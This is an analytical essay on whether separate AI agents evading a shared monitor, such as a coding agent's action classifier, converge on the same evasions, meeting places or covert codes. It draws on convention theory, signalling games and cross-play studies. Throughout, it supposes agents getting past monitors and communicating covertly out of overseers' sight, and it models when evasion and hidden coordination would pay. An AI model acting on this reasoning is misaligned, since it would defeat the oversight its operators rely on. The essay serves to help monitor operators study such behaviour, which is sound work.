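# Do independent AI agents evading the same monitor converge on shared covert conventions?

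## What it would mean for separate agents to converge

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, opening web pages, and writing to people or other programs. Companies run such agents in large numbers, often with an automated monitor that reads what the agents write or do and flags or blocks some of it. Monitors miss things, and when many agents face the same monitor, each may find its own way past it, or they may all end up with the same evasion, meeting place or code. The difference matters to whoever runs the monitor, because unrelated lapses call for a different remedy than agents that can understand one another.

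### Agent instances, monitors and optimization

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. This could count as one agent, because the copies start out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own tasks and memory. The paper is about legal responsibility for damage, and for that purpose the boundary may have to follow shared goals. For a question about convergence, the finer count is more useful. An agent instance is one separate run of a model, with its own task and memory, so the household has eighteen of them.

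One widely used monitor is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Before each action runs, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks it for risks such as mass file deletion or leaks of sensitive data, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for a different approach to the blocked ones. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many instances working for unrelated users therefore face much the same check.

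A process optimizes against a monitor when it keeps the behaviour the monitor lets through and drops the rest, even if no agent wants to fool the monitor. Training does this when developers score a model's outputs partly on the monitor's verdict and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The pressure can also be indirect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which covers monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, warns that training can shape that reasoning even when no part of the score is computed from it.

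Selection among attempts does not need such a score. Suppose developers use a monitor to find faults, patch what it finds, and train again. Over many rounds, the surviving faults will tend to be those the monitor misses, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes as a possible evolutionary pressure across training runs. Trial and error within one session occurs in the auto-mode case, where an action fails the check and the agent tries another. The new action will usually just be a safer way to do the job, but blocking and retrying does not by itself separate a safer action from an equally risky one that the classifier happens to pass.

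Convergence depends heavily on where a learned evasion is stored. An evasion learned in training is stored in the model's weights, so every later instance starts with it. If an instance instead finds one by trial during a session, it is lost when the session ends unless the instance saves it somewhere. So if developers train one model against a monitor and then run ten thousand copies, identical evasions across those copies may reflect a single discovery made in training.

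### Three outcomes that look alike from outside

In a toy example, a filter deletes any message containing "yes" or "no". Two agents with no contact must each report answers through it, and both switch to colours. One writes "blue" for yes and "red" for no, and the other does the reverse. The filter passes all their messages, and their logs look very similar because both use the same two words. But if the agents ever exchanged messages, each would misread every answer from the other and do worse than if it had guessed at random.

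Language models do produce such mismatches. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), models play a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can turn on a light or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall and show Bob the animal, which guarantees a net 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to mean dog and called that the natural convention. The game had no monitor, but a monitor would not have helped, because both models already used the light to signal the animal and disagreed only about what "on" meant.

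"Converge" therefore covers three outcomes, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Parallel evasion means that separate agents exploit the same weakness of a monitor, whether or not they understand one another. To establish it, an investigator needs a record of what each agent got past the monitor and a way to classify the weaknesses. The classification needs scrutiny, because coarse enough categories will make almost any set of evasions look parallel. For example, the two agents above did the same thing if the category is "replaced a forbidden word", but not if it is "used blue for yes".

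Agents converge on a meeting place when they go to the same file, page or channel. To assess this, an investigator needs to know where each agent went and where else it could have gone, but doesn't have to interpret anything. The alternatives matter because a match among two possible places is much weaker evidence than a match among two thousand.

Sharing a code takes much more agreement than choosing the same meeting place, because the agents must agree on what every signal means. Two agents choosing at random among ten meeting places will match one time in ten. But ten signals can be paired one-to-one with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, so agents that use the same ten signals may still give them different meanings. Since similar messages don't establish that agents share a code, the test is whether a receiver from one run can decode messages from a sender in another, a mixed pairing that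 researchers call cross-play.

### When a regularity is a convention

The word "convention" has a stricter sense than "something they all do". David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets it out. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to have dinner together at either of two restaurants, and the only bad result is going to different ones. A regularity in how a group handles a recurring problem of this kind is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to, and all have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Each must also prefer that everyone conform, provided that nearly everyone else does. Finally, there must be an incompatible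 alternative that they would have been just as ready to follow if the others had followed it. Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Driving on the right is a convention because drivers do it expecting others to do the same. Eating and sleeping are not conventions, even though everybody does them, because people don't do them on account of what they expect others to do. Agents may likewise evade a monitor in the same way without sharing a convention. If the monitor has only one hole, every agent that gets through uses it, regardless of what it expects other agents to do.

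Agents that have never met have trouble meeting the expectation clause, and more trouble meeting the common knowledge requirement, so a strict Lewisian would hesitate to credit them with any convention. Philosophers have criticized this strictness on several grounds. Tyler Burge argued that participants need not know that an alternative exists, since an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. His amendment helps with models that call their own arbitrary choice natural. A practical definition drops common knowledge and treats a convention as one of several equally workable ways of doing something, followed because others are expected to follow it. A convention is covert when its users understand its meaning and the monitor does not. Showing that agents follow a convention for this reason remains hard, because ten copies of a model that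 all write "blue" out of habit show only a regularity.

### Three routes to the same answer

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in about 350 cultures and interpreted the pattern as a general law of social development. Francis Galton objected that cultures can resemble each other because one borrowed from another or because both descend from a common ancestor, and that Tylor could not count the cases as independent evidence until someone ruled out these explanations. The same objection applies more strongly to AI agents, and there is one more possible explanation for their similarities.

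Borrowing corresponds to copying, where an agent adopts a practice after seeing another agent use it. Common descent corresponds to a shared prior, a preference that agents hold before any contact, for example because they come from the same model or from similar training data. Agents can also converge by reasoning about what others will choose. An agent that wants to match a stranger can look for a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, and choose it because it stands out, even if it would never have chosen it otherwise.

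*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separated the last two by asking the same open questions with and without a reason to match. The 16 language models answered "1" in 5.8% of cases when asked only for a positive number, and in 78.8% when matching another model would earn a reward. The models' habits were the same in both conditions, so a habit of saying "1" cannot explain the increase. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with three instructions taken from earlier experiments on people: pick an option, guess what a partner will pick, or try to coordinate with the partner.

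The meaning of "independent" depends on which route to convergence is being studied. To rule out copying, an experimenter must prevent all contact between agents, including through shared files, shared memory and web pages where one agent can read another's output. Training data is harder to classify, because a model trained on earlier agents' transcripts has in a sense copied them, but its instances then carry the result as a shared prior. To show that agents converged by reasoning, the experimenter must prevent contact and also measure what the agents choose when they have no reason to match. To show that they found the same answer with no common starting point, the experimenter would have to use models with different designers and different training data. Below, "independent" means only that the agents had no contact, unless stated otherwise.

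Statistical independence is a stronger condition, and instances of one model never meet it in the sense that matters here. Two events are statistically independent if learning about one gives an observer no information about the other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, measured how far language models fall short of this. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, without any communication between instances. They then split each error into a part shared by every run of a model on a given question and a part specific to one run. On a fixed question, the run-specific parts were essentially uncorrelated, as expected from separate random draws. Across questions, however, the errors of two runs of the same model correlated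 at about 0.91, because both included the shared part.

The usual way to express the loss is an effective number of independent agents,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ the correlation between any two. With no correlation, thirty agents count as thirty. With $\rho$ at 0.906 they count as 1.1.

Mixing different models does less to make agents independent than one might hope. Fortuna and Bertalanič put the correlation between different models at 0.59, which would make thirty agents equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often give the same wrong answer, and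 do so more when both are accurate or share characteristics. These results concern errors on factual questions and forecasts, and they don't identify the cause. Similar training text would produce such correlations, but so would misleading questions. Still, the correlations make it hard to rule out a common origin just because the agents' models come from two different companies.

### Measuring agreement

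For a single choice from a list, the standard measure is the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen agents picked the same option. If $m_j$ of $n$ agents chose option $j$, the first agent drawn has a chance of $m_j/n$ of being one of them. Of the $n-1$ agents left, $m_j-1$ made the same choice. Multiplying the two and adding up over all options gives

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

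Suppose ten agents choose among five meeting places, and six go to one, three to another and one to a third. Then $CI = (6\cdot5 + 3\cdot2 + 1\cdot0)/(10\cdot9) = 36/90 = 0.40$. Two agents choosing uniformly at random would match with probability one in five, so the expected value is 0.20. Ten such agents would reach 0.40 or more only about once in a hundred tries. Aharon and colleagues also report a normalised version, the index times the number of options, which averages 1 under uniform random choice and equals 2 here.

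The chance rate of 0.20 assumes that all five places were open and equally attractive, so an observed rate of 0.40 may not show convergence. If the monitor had closed two of the places, random choice among the other three would give 0.33, and ten agents would reach 0.40 by luck about 18% of the time. The agents might also be copies of a model that, when asked to name any of the five places for no particular purpose, names the first 60% of the time, the second 30%, the third 10% and the last two never. Two copies would then match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 without coordinating, and an observed 0.40 would not be evidence of coordination.

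The second kind of correction is large in real data. Ballestero and colleagues, who call the same index the agreement rate, asked their models and 301 people for things like a city, a colour or a flower:

| Who meets whom | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% |

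The 72% agreement is 14 points above the 58% the models reached on the plain question, a slightly smaller gain than people showed. Comparing it with uniform chance would make the effect look much larger, because the world has thousands of cities. The 58% also depends on the wording. Only the version that rewarded matching had told the models to think thoroughly. When the experimenters added that instruction to the plain question, agreement between copies of the 14 models still available fell from 57% to 45%, which nearly doubles the gain that can be attributed to the reward.

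For agents under a monitor, the corresponding baseline would be how much the same models agree on the same task with the monitor switched off. If they agree just as much without it, the monitor's influence doesn't explain their agreement.

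## Why one shared monitor could push agents together or apart

A monitor can change how often agents agree even when no agent cares what the others do. When agents do care, the effect also depends on whether they gain by matching or by differing. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophy paper about people who coordinate with their own later selves, describes three simple games that cover the possibilities. In a matching game, players gain by choosing the same option, as drivers do when choosing a side of the road. In a complementary game, they gain by choosing differently, as when one dancer steps forward and the other steps back. In a signalling game, one player knows something the other needs to know and can communicate it only through a signal.

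Agents looking for a common meeting place are playing the matching game, and agents exchanging information are playing the signalling game. Agents that only want to get past a fixed monitor, which always applies the same rule, may not be in a game with each other at all, because one agent's success need not affect another's. But if developers keep retraining the monitor on the evasions they find, making it an adaptive monitor, an agent is safer doing something few others do, and the agents are playing a complementary game.

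### Twenty-four codes for four messages

David Lewis introduced the signalling game to answer an objection by W. V. Quine. The objection was that conventions seem to be agreements, but people could not have agreed on the first language without already having a language to agree in. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis replied that conventions can arise without agreement. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2013), in *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games*, analyse one of his examples, in which a helper stands behind a truck and gestures to a driver steering into a narrow space. The helper gestures as he does because he expects the driver to respond in a certain way, and she responds that way because she expects him to gesture accordingly.

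In the general game, chance selects a state of the world and the sender sees it. The sender transmits one signal, and the receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it. A code that gives every state its own signal, together with a receiver who decodes all the signals correctly, is what Lewis called a signalling system. Dassiou and Glycopantis count the ways to assign $m$ signals to $n$ states without using any signal twice as

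$$\frac{m!}{(m-n)!}.$$

Four states and four signals give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes, and two spare signals would raise the number to 360. All the codes work equally well, so the payoffs give the players no reason to prefer one.

Two agents that each pick one of the 24 codes at random understand each other a quarter of the time on average, because any given signal has a one in four chance of meaning the same thing to both. But pairs vary widely. Of the 24 codes the receiver might pick, one matches the sender's completely, six match it on two messages, eight on one and nine on none. So about 4% of random pairs share the whole code, and more than a third can't communicate at all. The success rate is lower for larger codes, because a random pair agrees on an average of one message however many there are. With ten messages, the rate is one in ten.

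### Learning a code through repeated play

Lewis assumed rational players who know a great deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that the model works without much of this. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, he replaced rational choice with natural selection or, in some cases, simple forms of learning.

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses a common picture of the learning, in which the sender and receiver draw balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls labeled with signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls labeled with acts. On each turn, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act on it. If the act is right, both put back the ball they drew and add another like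 it.

With two states, two signals and one ball of each kind in every urn, the players start with a 50% success rate. If the sender happens to draw signal *a* in state 1 and the receiver happens to act correctly, each then has two balls favouring that choice and one against. The success rate rises to 61% in state 1 but falls to 42% in state 2, because a receiver who sees *a* now leans towards the wrong act for state 2. When the players succeed in state 2, however, they have used signal *b* 60% of the time, so *b* tends to become the signal for that state. A code can develop this way without either player knowing it exists.

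*Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) summarises Skyrms's account, in which meaning emerges when players break the symmetry among several possible signalling systems by converging on one. In the urn example, an accident in the first round favours one system. This explains how two agents that practise together come to understand each other, but gives no reason to expect a stranger to understand them. If nothing biases the learning, two separate pairs that each develop a full code for four messages have a 1 in 24 chance of developing the same one. Sometimes a pair won't develop a full code, since simulated players with more than two states can fail to reach a perfect one.

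Even a connected population can end up with more than one code. *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) modelled agents that learn whom to interact with as well as how to signal. Some formed stable groups with hybrid codes, sending signals by one code and reading them by another. Two agents of the same hybrid type would misunderstand each other, but each type learned to visit the complementary type almost exclusively. Successful communication within a group is therefore weak evidence that all its members share a code.

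Players who reason about repeated play can break a symmetry faster than urn learners. Suppose two agents want to end up in the same one of three identical rooms and have no shared names for them. If they choose at random, they meet with probability one in three. If they miss and each learns where the other went, both can go next to the third room, the only one neither chose. With two rooms, a miss leaves no unchosen room, so they have to keep randomizing, and the first meeting takes two rounds on average. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out optimal strategies for similar repeated games, where players have identical preferences but don't know how their partners will respond when there are several solutions. In some of their examples, players use precedents as focal points. In others, players sometimes make an early move that is poor in itself because it might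 create a useful precedent.

Lewis treated precedent as a source of salience, because a solution stands out if it worked last time. He also noticed that precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose I phone you, the line drops, and I call back. The next day you phone me and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that I call back again, or that the original caller, who is now you, calls back. People get around this ambiguity because they mostly notice the same analogies. *The emergence of salience*, by Alberti, Hargreaves Heap and Sugden, reports experiments in which people played a series of similar but not identical coordination games. They began no better than chance and gradually reached the success rates usual in games with an obvious focal point, apparently by choosing whatever resembled earlier successes.

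All of these routes require an agent to get feedback and remember it. An agent instance that starts fresh and never learns what happened to its message has no precedent to follow. It could still leave marks for later instances. *Convention for One* describes a similar case, in which a woman tips over her medicine bottle at night to remind herself in the morning that she has taken her pill. She remembers what the mark means, but a later instance may have to work that out from the mark alone.

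### Focal points and three kinds of salience

Agents with no chance to practise have to choose the same convention on the first attempt. Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced focal points, gave people coordination problems without letting them communicate. According to Lewis, they often did much better than chance by looking for an option that was unique in some conspicuous way, even if it was uniquely bad. Lewis's examples of people who have to coordinate this way include "conspirators being shadowed", for whom talking first would be too risky. Agents whose messages a monitor reads are in much the same position.

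Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three ways in which a person might arrive at such an option:

- With primary salience, people choose whatever comes to their own minds, with no thought of a partner.
- With secondary salience, they guess what will come to the partner's mind and choose that.
- With Schelling salience, they look for a rule that would lead both players to the same option if both followed it.

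For example, people who only had to name a positive number favoured 7, but people who had to match a partner favoured 1. The rule "take the smallest" helps partners match because it leaves exactly one answer, whereas favourite numbers vary from person to person. Aharon and colleagues gave language models pick, guess and coordinate instructions that follow roughly the same division.

Lewis's account of why salience works makes the three look less separate. People may choose the salient option as a last resort, or expect others to, or expect others to expect it. Once people have these expectations, they all have a good reason to choose that option. A focal point can therefore survive in a group where nobody would choose it as a last resort, even though that habit is supposedly its basis.

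A focal rule can also cut 24 codes down to one. If four messages and four signals both have an obvious order, pairing them in order stands out. Choosing is harder when two pairings seem equally natural, as happened to Gemini and GPT-5.2 with the cat, the dog and the light.

The three kinds of salience lead to different behaviour when a monitor blocks the obvious choice. Agents relying on primary salience move to the next thing that comes to mind. Agents relying on secondary salience have to guess whether the monitor blocked their partner too. Agents looking for a common rule can apply it to whatever is left, but they will match only if the same options are left for both. A single shared monitor makes that more likely than two different monitors would, because agents that have never met still run into the same blocks and so share some experience.

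### What a filter does to a shared prior

Now suppose that the agents care only about getting through. Each has the same prior over five options, choosing them with probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. If the monitor blocks an agent's choice, the agent draws again from the same prior until something passes. This is equivalent to deleting the blocked options and scaling up the others so that they sum to 1. The chance that two agents match is the sum of the squared probabilities. With nothing blocked it is

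$$0.50^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.325.$$

If the monitor blocks the favourite, the probabilities of the other four become 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the match probability falls to 0.30. If it blocks all but the last two, their probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, and the match probability rises to 0.56.

| Options still open | Chance that two agents match | Chance if agents chose uniformly | Ratio |
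|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.325 | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| Last four | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| Last three | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Last two | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Last one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So a strict monitor can create agreement among agents that aren't trying to agree, and a lenient one can reduce it. The last column shows that agreement falls relative to uniform choice as the monitor gets stricter. The agents match more often because they have fewer options, while their shared prior contributes less at each step.

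The fall after the first block depends on having a dominant favourite. Let $S$ be the match probability before the block and $p$ the share of the blocked option. Afterwards the match probability is $(S-p^2)/(1-p)^2$, which is lower than $S$ only if

$$p > \frac{2S}{1+S}.$$

In the example this threshold is 0.49. The favourite, at 0.50, only just exceeds it, and blocking any other single option would raise agreement. With a favourite at 0.80 and four other options at 0.05 each, blocking the favourite would cut the match probability from 0.65 to 0.25. With three options at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, blocking the favourite would raise the match probability from 0.345 to 0.51.

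These results assume that agents choose with some randomness. If every copy of a model takes its most preferred option that passes the monitor, all the copies match in every row of the table, and blocking the favourite moves them all to the second choice. Blocking options can change the match rate more when agents have different priors. Suppose one model chooses X 60% of the time and otherwise Y, while another chooses X 60% of the time and otherwise Z. They match with probability 0.36, but if the monitor blocks X, they never match. If instead their favourites differ and they share a second choice at 40%, they match with probability 0.16, and blocking both favourites makes them always match.

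The assumption that the remaining shares simply scale up is more doubtful. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, tested a similar assumption on 100 people at the University of East Anglia. People tried to match a random partner's answer in 16 categories, such as fruits, metals and car makers. In half of the categories they could name anything, and in the other half they had to choose from the five most common answers in a pilot. If shares simply scaled up, removing the rare answers should have raised agreement slightly. Agreement rose significantly only for metals, where the coordination index went from 0.24 to 0.57. It fell in six categories, although four of those falls reached only the 10% significance level. For fruits, the index dropped from 0.62 to 0.41.

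The most popular answer also changed in half of the categories. Norwich, where the university is, replaced London, and Ferrari replaced Ford. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues then tested seven rules that people might use, such as choosing their favourite or the odd one out. If everyone had used the same rule, any of the seven would have produced more agreement when people had the short list. But people switched between rules depending on whether they had a list, which helps explain why the lists didn't produce more agreement.

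How far this undermines the filter example depends on whether the agent reconsiders its options after being blocked. An agent that is blocked and draws again from an unchanged prior will behave as the table assumes. An agent that can see the remaining options and reconsiders them may form a new favourite, in which case its earlier preferences are a poor predictor of its next choice. The people in the experiment were also trying to match each other, unlike the agents in the table.

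### Why an adaptive monitor favours diversity

An evasion is more likely to be stopped if many agents use it. Common use leaves many examples, which a classifier usually needs to learn from, and developers have more reason to fix a common evasion than a rare one.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues began the game-theoretic study of this problem with *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Most classifiers at the time learned from past data as if nobody would react to them. Dalvi and colleagues instead assumed that a spammer will alter a message when doing so gets it past the filter and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of the change. The designer predicts these alterations and builds a filter that accounts for them. In their spam experiments, this filter greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

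Their model includes a reason for evaders to converge and a reason for them to diverge. Spammers with the same goals and costs who face the same fixed filter have the same cheapest way past it, so they will tend to find it without knowing about each other. A designer who anticipates them will guard against that method first, so it will no longer be the cheapest. But the model allows each side only one move, so it doesn't show where a long contest would settle.

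In a simpler game, five evasions work equally well and developers can watch for only one at a time. If agents use one evasion more than the others, developers should watch for that one, and agents should then switch to others. The only stable outcome is for agents to use each evasion 20% of the time and for developers to watch for each 20% of the time. Two agents then choose the same evasion with probability 0.20, compared with 0.325 under the prior in the earlier example.

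Salience gives agents little help here, because an evasion that stands out to every agent will probably stand out to the developers as well. In a matching game, thinking further about what the other player expects gives a player more reasons for the same choice. Lewis mentions a different case, from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which players choosing between Minsk and Pinsk want not to conform to each other's expectations. Each further step of reasoning can then reverse the answer, so the players reason in a circle.

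Agents may still behave alike even when they would benefit from differing. Lottery players do better if they pick numbers nobody else has, since winners share the prize, but many still pick the same ones. Lewis gives the example of four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood until they agree that Morgan will go north, Jones east, Owen south and Griffith west. This works because the campers have names, so one rule can send them in different directions. Copies of a model with identical instructions have nothing comparable to tell them apart, so they would have to randomize or find some difference in their circumstances.

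*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models do badly when they need to choose differently from a copy of themselves. The researchers had pairs of copies play a single round without communicating, after telling them that the other player was running the same model. In a game that rewarded choosing differently, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, on a scale where 0 is a standard game-theoretic benchmark and −1 is the worst possible joint result. Two stronger hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, generally beat the benchmark, so being a copy doesn't by itself cause the failure. Other games involved teams of two or three, and both teams' payoffs fell as more agents used the same resource. When these games had two options, eight of the eleven open-weight models fell below the benchmark. This setup is the closest in the study to an adaptive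 monitor, but the researchers didn't test the hosted models on it.

Adaptation can also eventually produce uniformity. The game with five evasions assumes that developers must stop watching for one evasion to watch for another. If every fix is permanent and agents never find new evasions, the monitor moves down the rows of the filter table, and agreement dips at first, then climbs as the options run out. The argument for diversity therefore holds only if developers can watch for a limited number of evasions or agents keep finding new ones.

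### Where the predictions differ

The forces can be put in one expression. Suppose an agent chooses an option that a share $x$ of the other agents also use. Getting past the monitor is worth $v$ to it. If it also wants to communicate, finding a partner on the same option is worth $b$, which comes to $bx$ on average. If developers retrain the monitor on what they find, popularity brings an expected loss of $rx$. The agent's expected payoff is

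$$v + (b-r)x.$$

A fixed monitor makes $r$ zero, and an agent that has no wish to communicate has $b$ equal to zero. That gives four cases:

| | Fixed monitor | Adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion only | Popularity makes no difference. Agreement reflects the shared prior and the number of options left. | Popularity hurts. Agents that learn from this spread out, and common evasions disappear first. |
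| Communication | Popularity helps. Agents that expect partners agree more than their shared prior implies. | Popularity helps if $b$ is larger than $r$ and hurts if it is smaller. |

Telling agents that others face the same monitor should increase their agreement on conventions if they want to communicate, but make little difference if they only want to evade a fixed monitor. An experimenter could check this without reading any of the agents' reasoning.

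The cases also differ in how agents respond to a small change in risk. An agent that only wants to evade should switch as soon as another option becomes slightly safer. Agents that use an option to find each other should stay until the extra risk outweighs the value of matching, or until they expect the others to switch too. Lewis similarly argues that a police fine for driving on the left does little to explain why people drive on the right, because anyone who expected all the other drivers to be on the left would drive there too, despite the fine.

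A failed attempt to communicate under a monitor may also leave an agent worse off than not trying. Suppose that a successful contact is worth 1, a failed one is worth $-c$, and doing nothing is worth 0. An agent should then try only if its chance of matching exceeds $c/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. Lewis discusses how the confidence needed varies with the payoffs. In his extreme case, a millionaire offers to divide his fortune equally among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, and Lewis takes it as practically certain that the millionaire will never have to pay. In the filter example, an agent choosing the favourite has a 50% chance of matching a stranger when nothing is blocked, and 67% when only two options remain. A strict monitor could make some attempts worthwhile that a lenient one would not.

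If a code's popularity attracts enough of the monitor's attention to outweigh the value of a large audience, agents that communicate should do better with separate codes in small groups than with one shared code. Such groups can be stable even without a monitor, as they were among the agents that chose their own partners in the network model. If agents split up this way, an investigator would find that they can communicate with their regular partners but not with strangers.

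Common evasions are easier for developers to find, so the evasions they know about will make agents look more alike than they are. This bias is worst under an adaptive monitor, where the evasions that last longest are the ones few agents use.

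## Trained agents that invent their own signals

If a code starts by accident and practice reinforces it, agents should understand the partners they practised with but misunderstand strangers. Researchers can test this by training agents in separate runs and then swapping their partners. Each run starts from different random settings and has no contact with the others. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely after it leads to reward.

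### Familiar partners and strangers

In a two-player game, run $i$ produces a strategy for each player, $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$. Let $J(a,b)$ be the average score when player 1 follows strategy $a$ and player 2 follows $b$. The self-play score pairs an agent with the partner it trained with:

$$SP(i) = J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2).$$

The cross-play score pairs it with a partner from another run. Hayler and colleagues average over both ways of seating the two runs:

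$$XP(i,j) = \frac{J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2) + J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)}{2}.$$

If self-play scores are high and cross-play scores are low, each run relies on something the other runs don't share. Researchers also use "self-play" to mean training in which agents practise only with their own partner.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the gap with a game of ten levers. Two players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing if they don't. Players trained together in self-play settle on one lever and score 1. Players from two different runs match about one time in ten. Their average score equals the coordination index, because they earn a point only when they match.

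Now suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play gives agents no reason to choose it, since partners who have learned to pick the same lever get more from any of the others. But two strangers who choose at random among the other nine get only 1/9, or about 0.11, on average, while two who both pick the 0.9 lever get 0.9. In 30 training runs, self-play agents learned to score 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

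### How a Hanabi hint gets a private meaning

Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each card has one of five colours and a rank from 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour in ascending order and score one point for each card they add, so the maximum is 25. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint. The hinting player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in a partner's hand that has it. Tokens are scarce, and players recover them mainly by discarding. The players lose one of their three lives when someone plays a card out of order.

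The rules guarantee the literal content of a hint, but hints are scarce, so players gain by making each one convey more. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, give the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. Such a convention can develop much as a code does in the urn model. If a player hints blue and the partner happens to play the leftmost card successfully, training makes both choices more likely. In another training run, a blue hint may come to mean something else.

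Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. The agents averaged 23.97 points with partners from their own training run and 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one mismatch, a player hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The gap is sometimes smaller. The 12 agents had four different network designs, which gave them more ways to differ. Hu and colleagues report that a published self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random settings, but they had picked that agent for its good cross-play. Ten SAD agents trained by Yu, Qiu and colleagues averaged 14.12 across runs.

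They also measured how much cross-play depends on similar behaviour. They trained 30 agents with three methods and played all 900 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would make the same move as the agent's training partner in the same situation. Scores rose almost linearly with this similarity (correlations between 0.87 and 0.91). The agents' strategies were fixed, so they did well only with new partners who behaved like their training partner.

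### How Other-Play removes arbitrary conventions

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, makes conventions useless if they depend on arbitrary labels. It works in three steps:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are relabelings that leave the rules and scores unchanged. In Hanabi, the players could swap the five colours in any of 120 ways and still have the same game.
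2. At the start of each practice game, each player gets its own random relabeling. The card that one player sees as blue may look red to the other.
3. The pair plays, and training reinforces whatever scored well.

Under these conditions, the rule "blue means play your leftmost card" works as intended only when both players see the same colour as blue, which happens one time in five. A hint's literal content is unaffected, because the hint still points to the same cards. Ranks also keep their meaning, because players must still play a 1 before a 2.

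Formally, Other-Play looks for the strategy pair

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabeling and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's strategy after relabeling. In the lever game, the nine equal levers are interchangeable, so a player who pulls one of them earns 0.11 on average. Training therefore settles on the lever that pays 0.9. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. The designers still have to agree on a training method, though they don't have to agree on any signal.

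In Hanabi, Other-Play raised scores when agents from different training runs were paired, and barely lowered scores in self-play. The table also includes agents trained on the extra task of predicting whether a card is playable, which encourages them to rely on the literal content of hints.

| Training method | With own partner | Across runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
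| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

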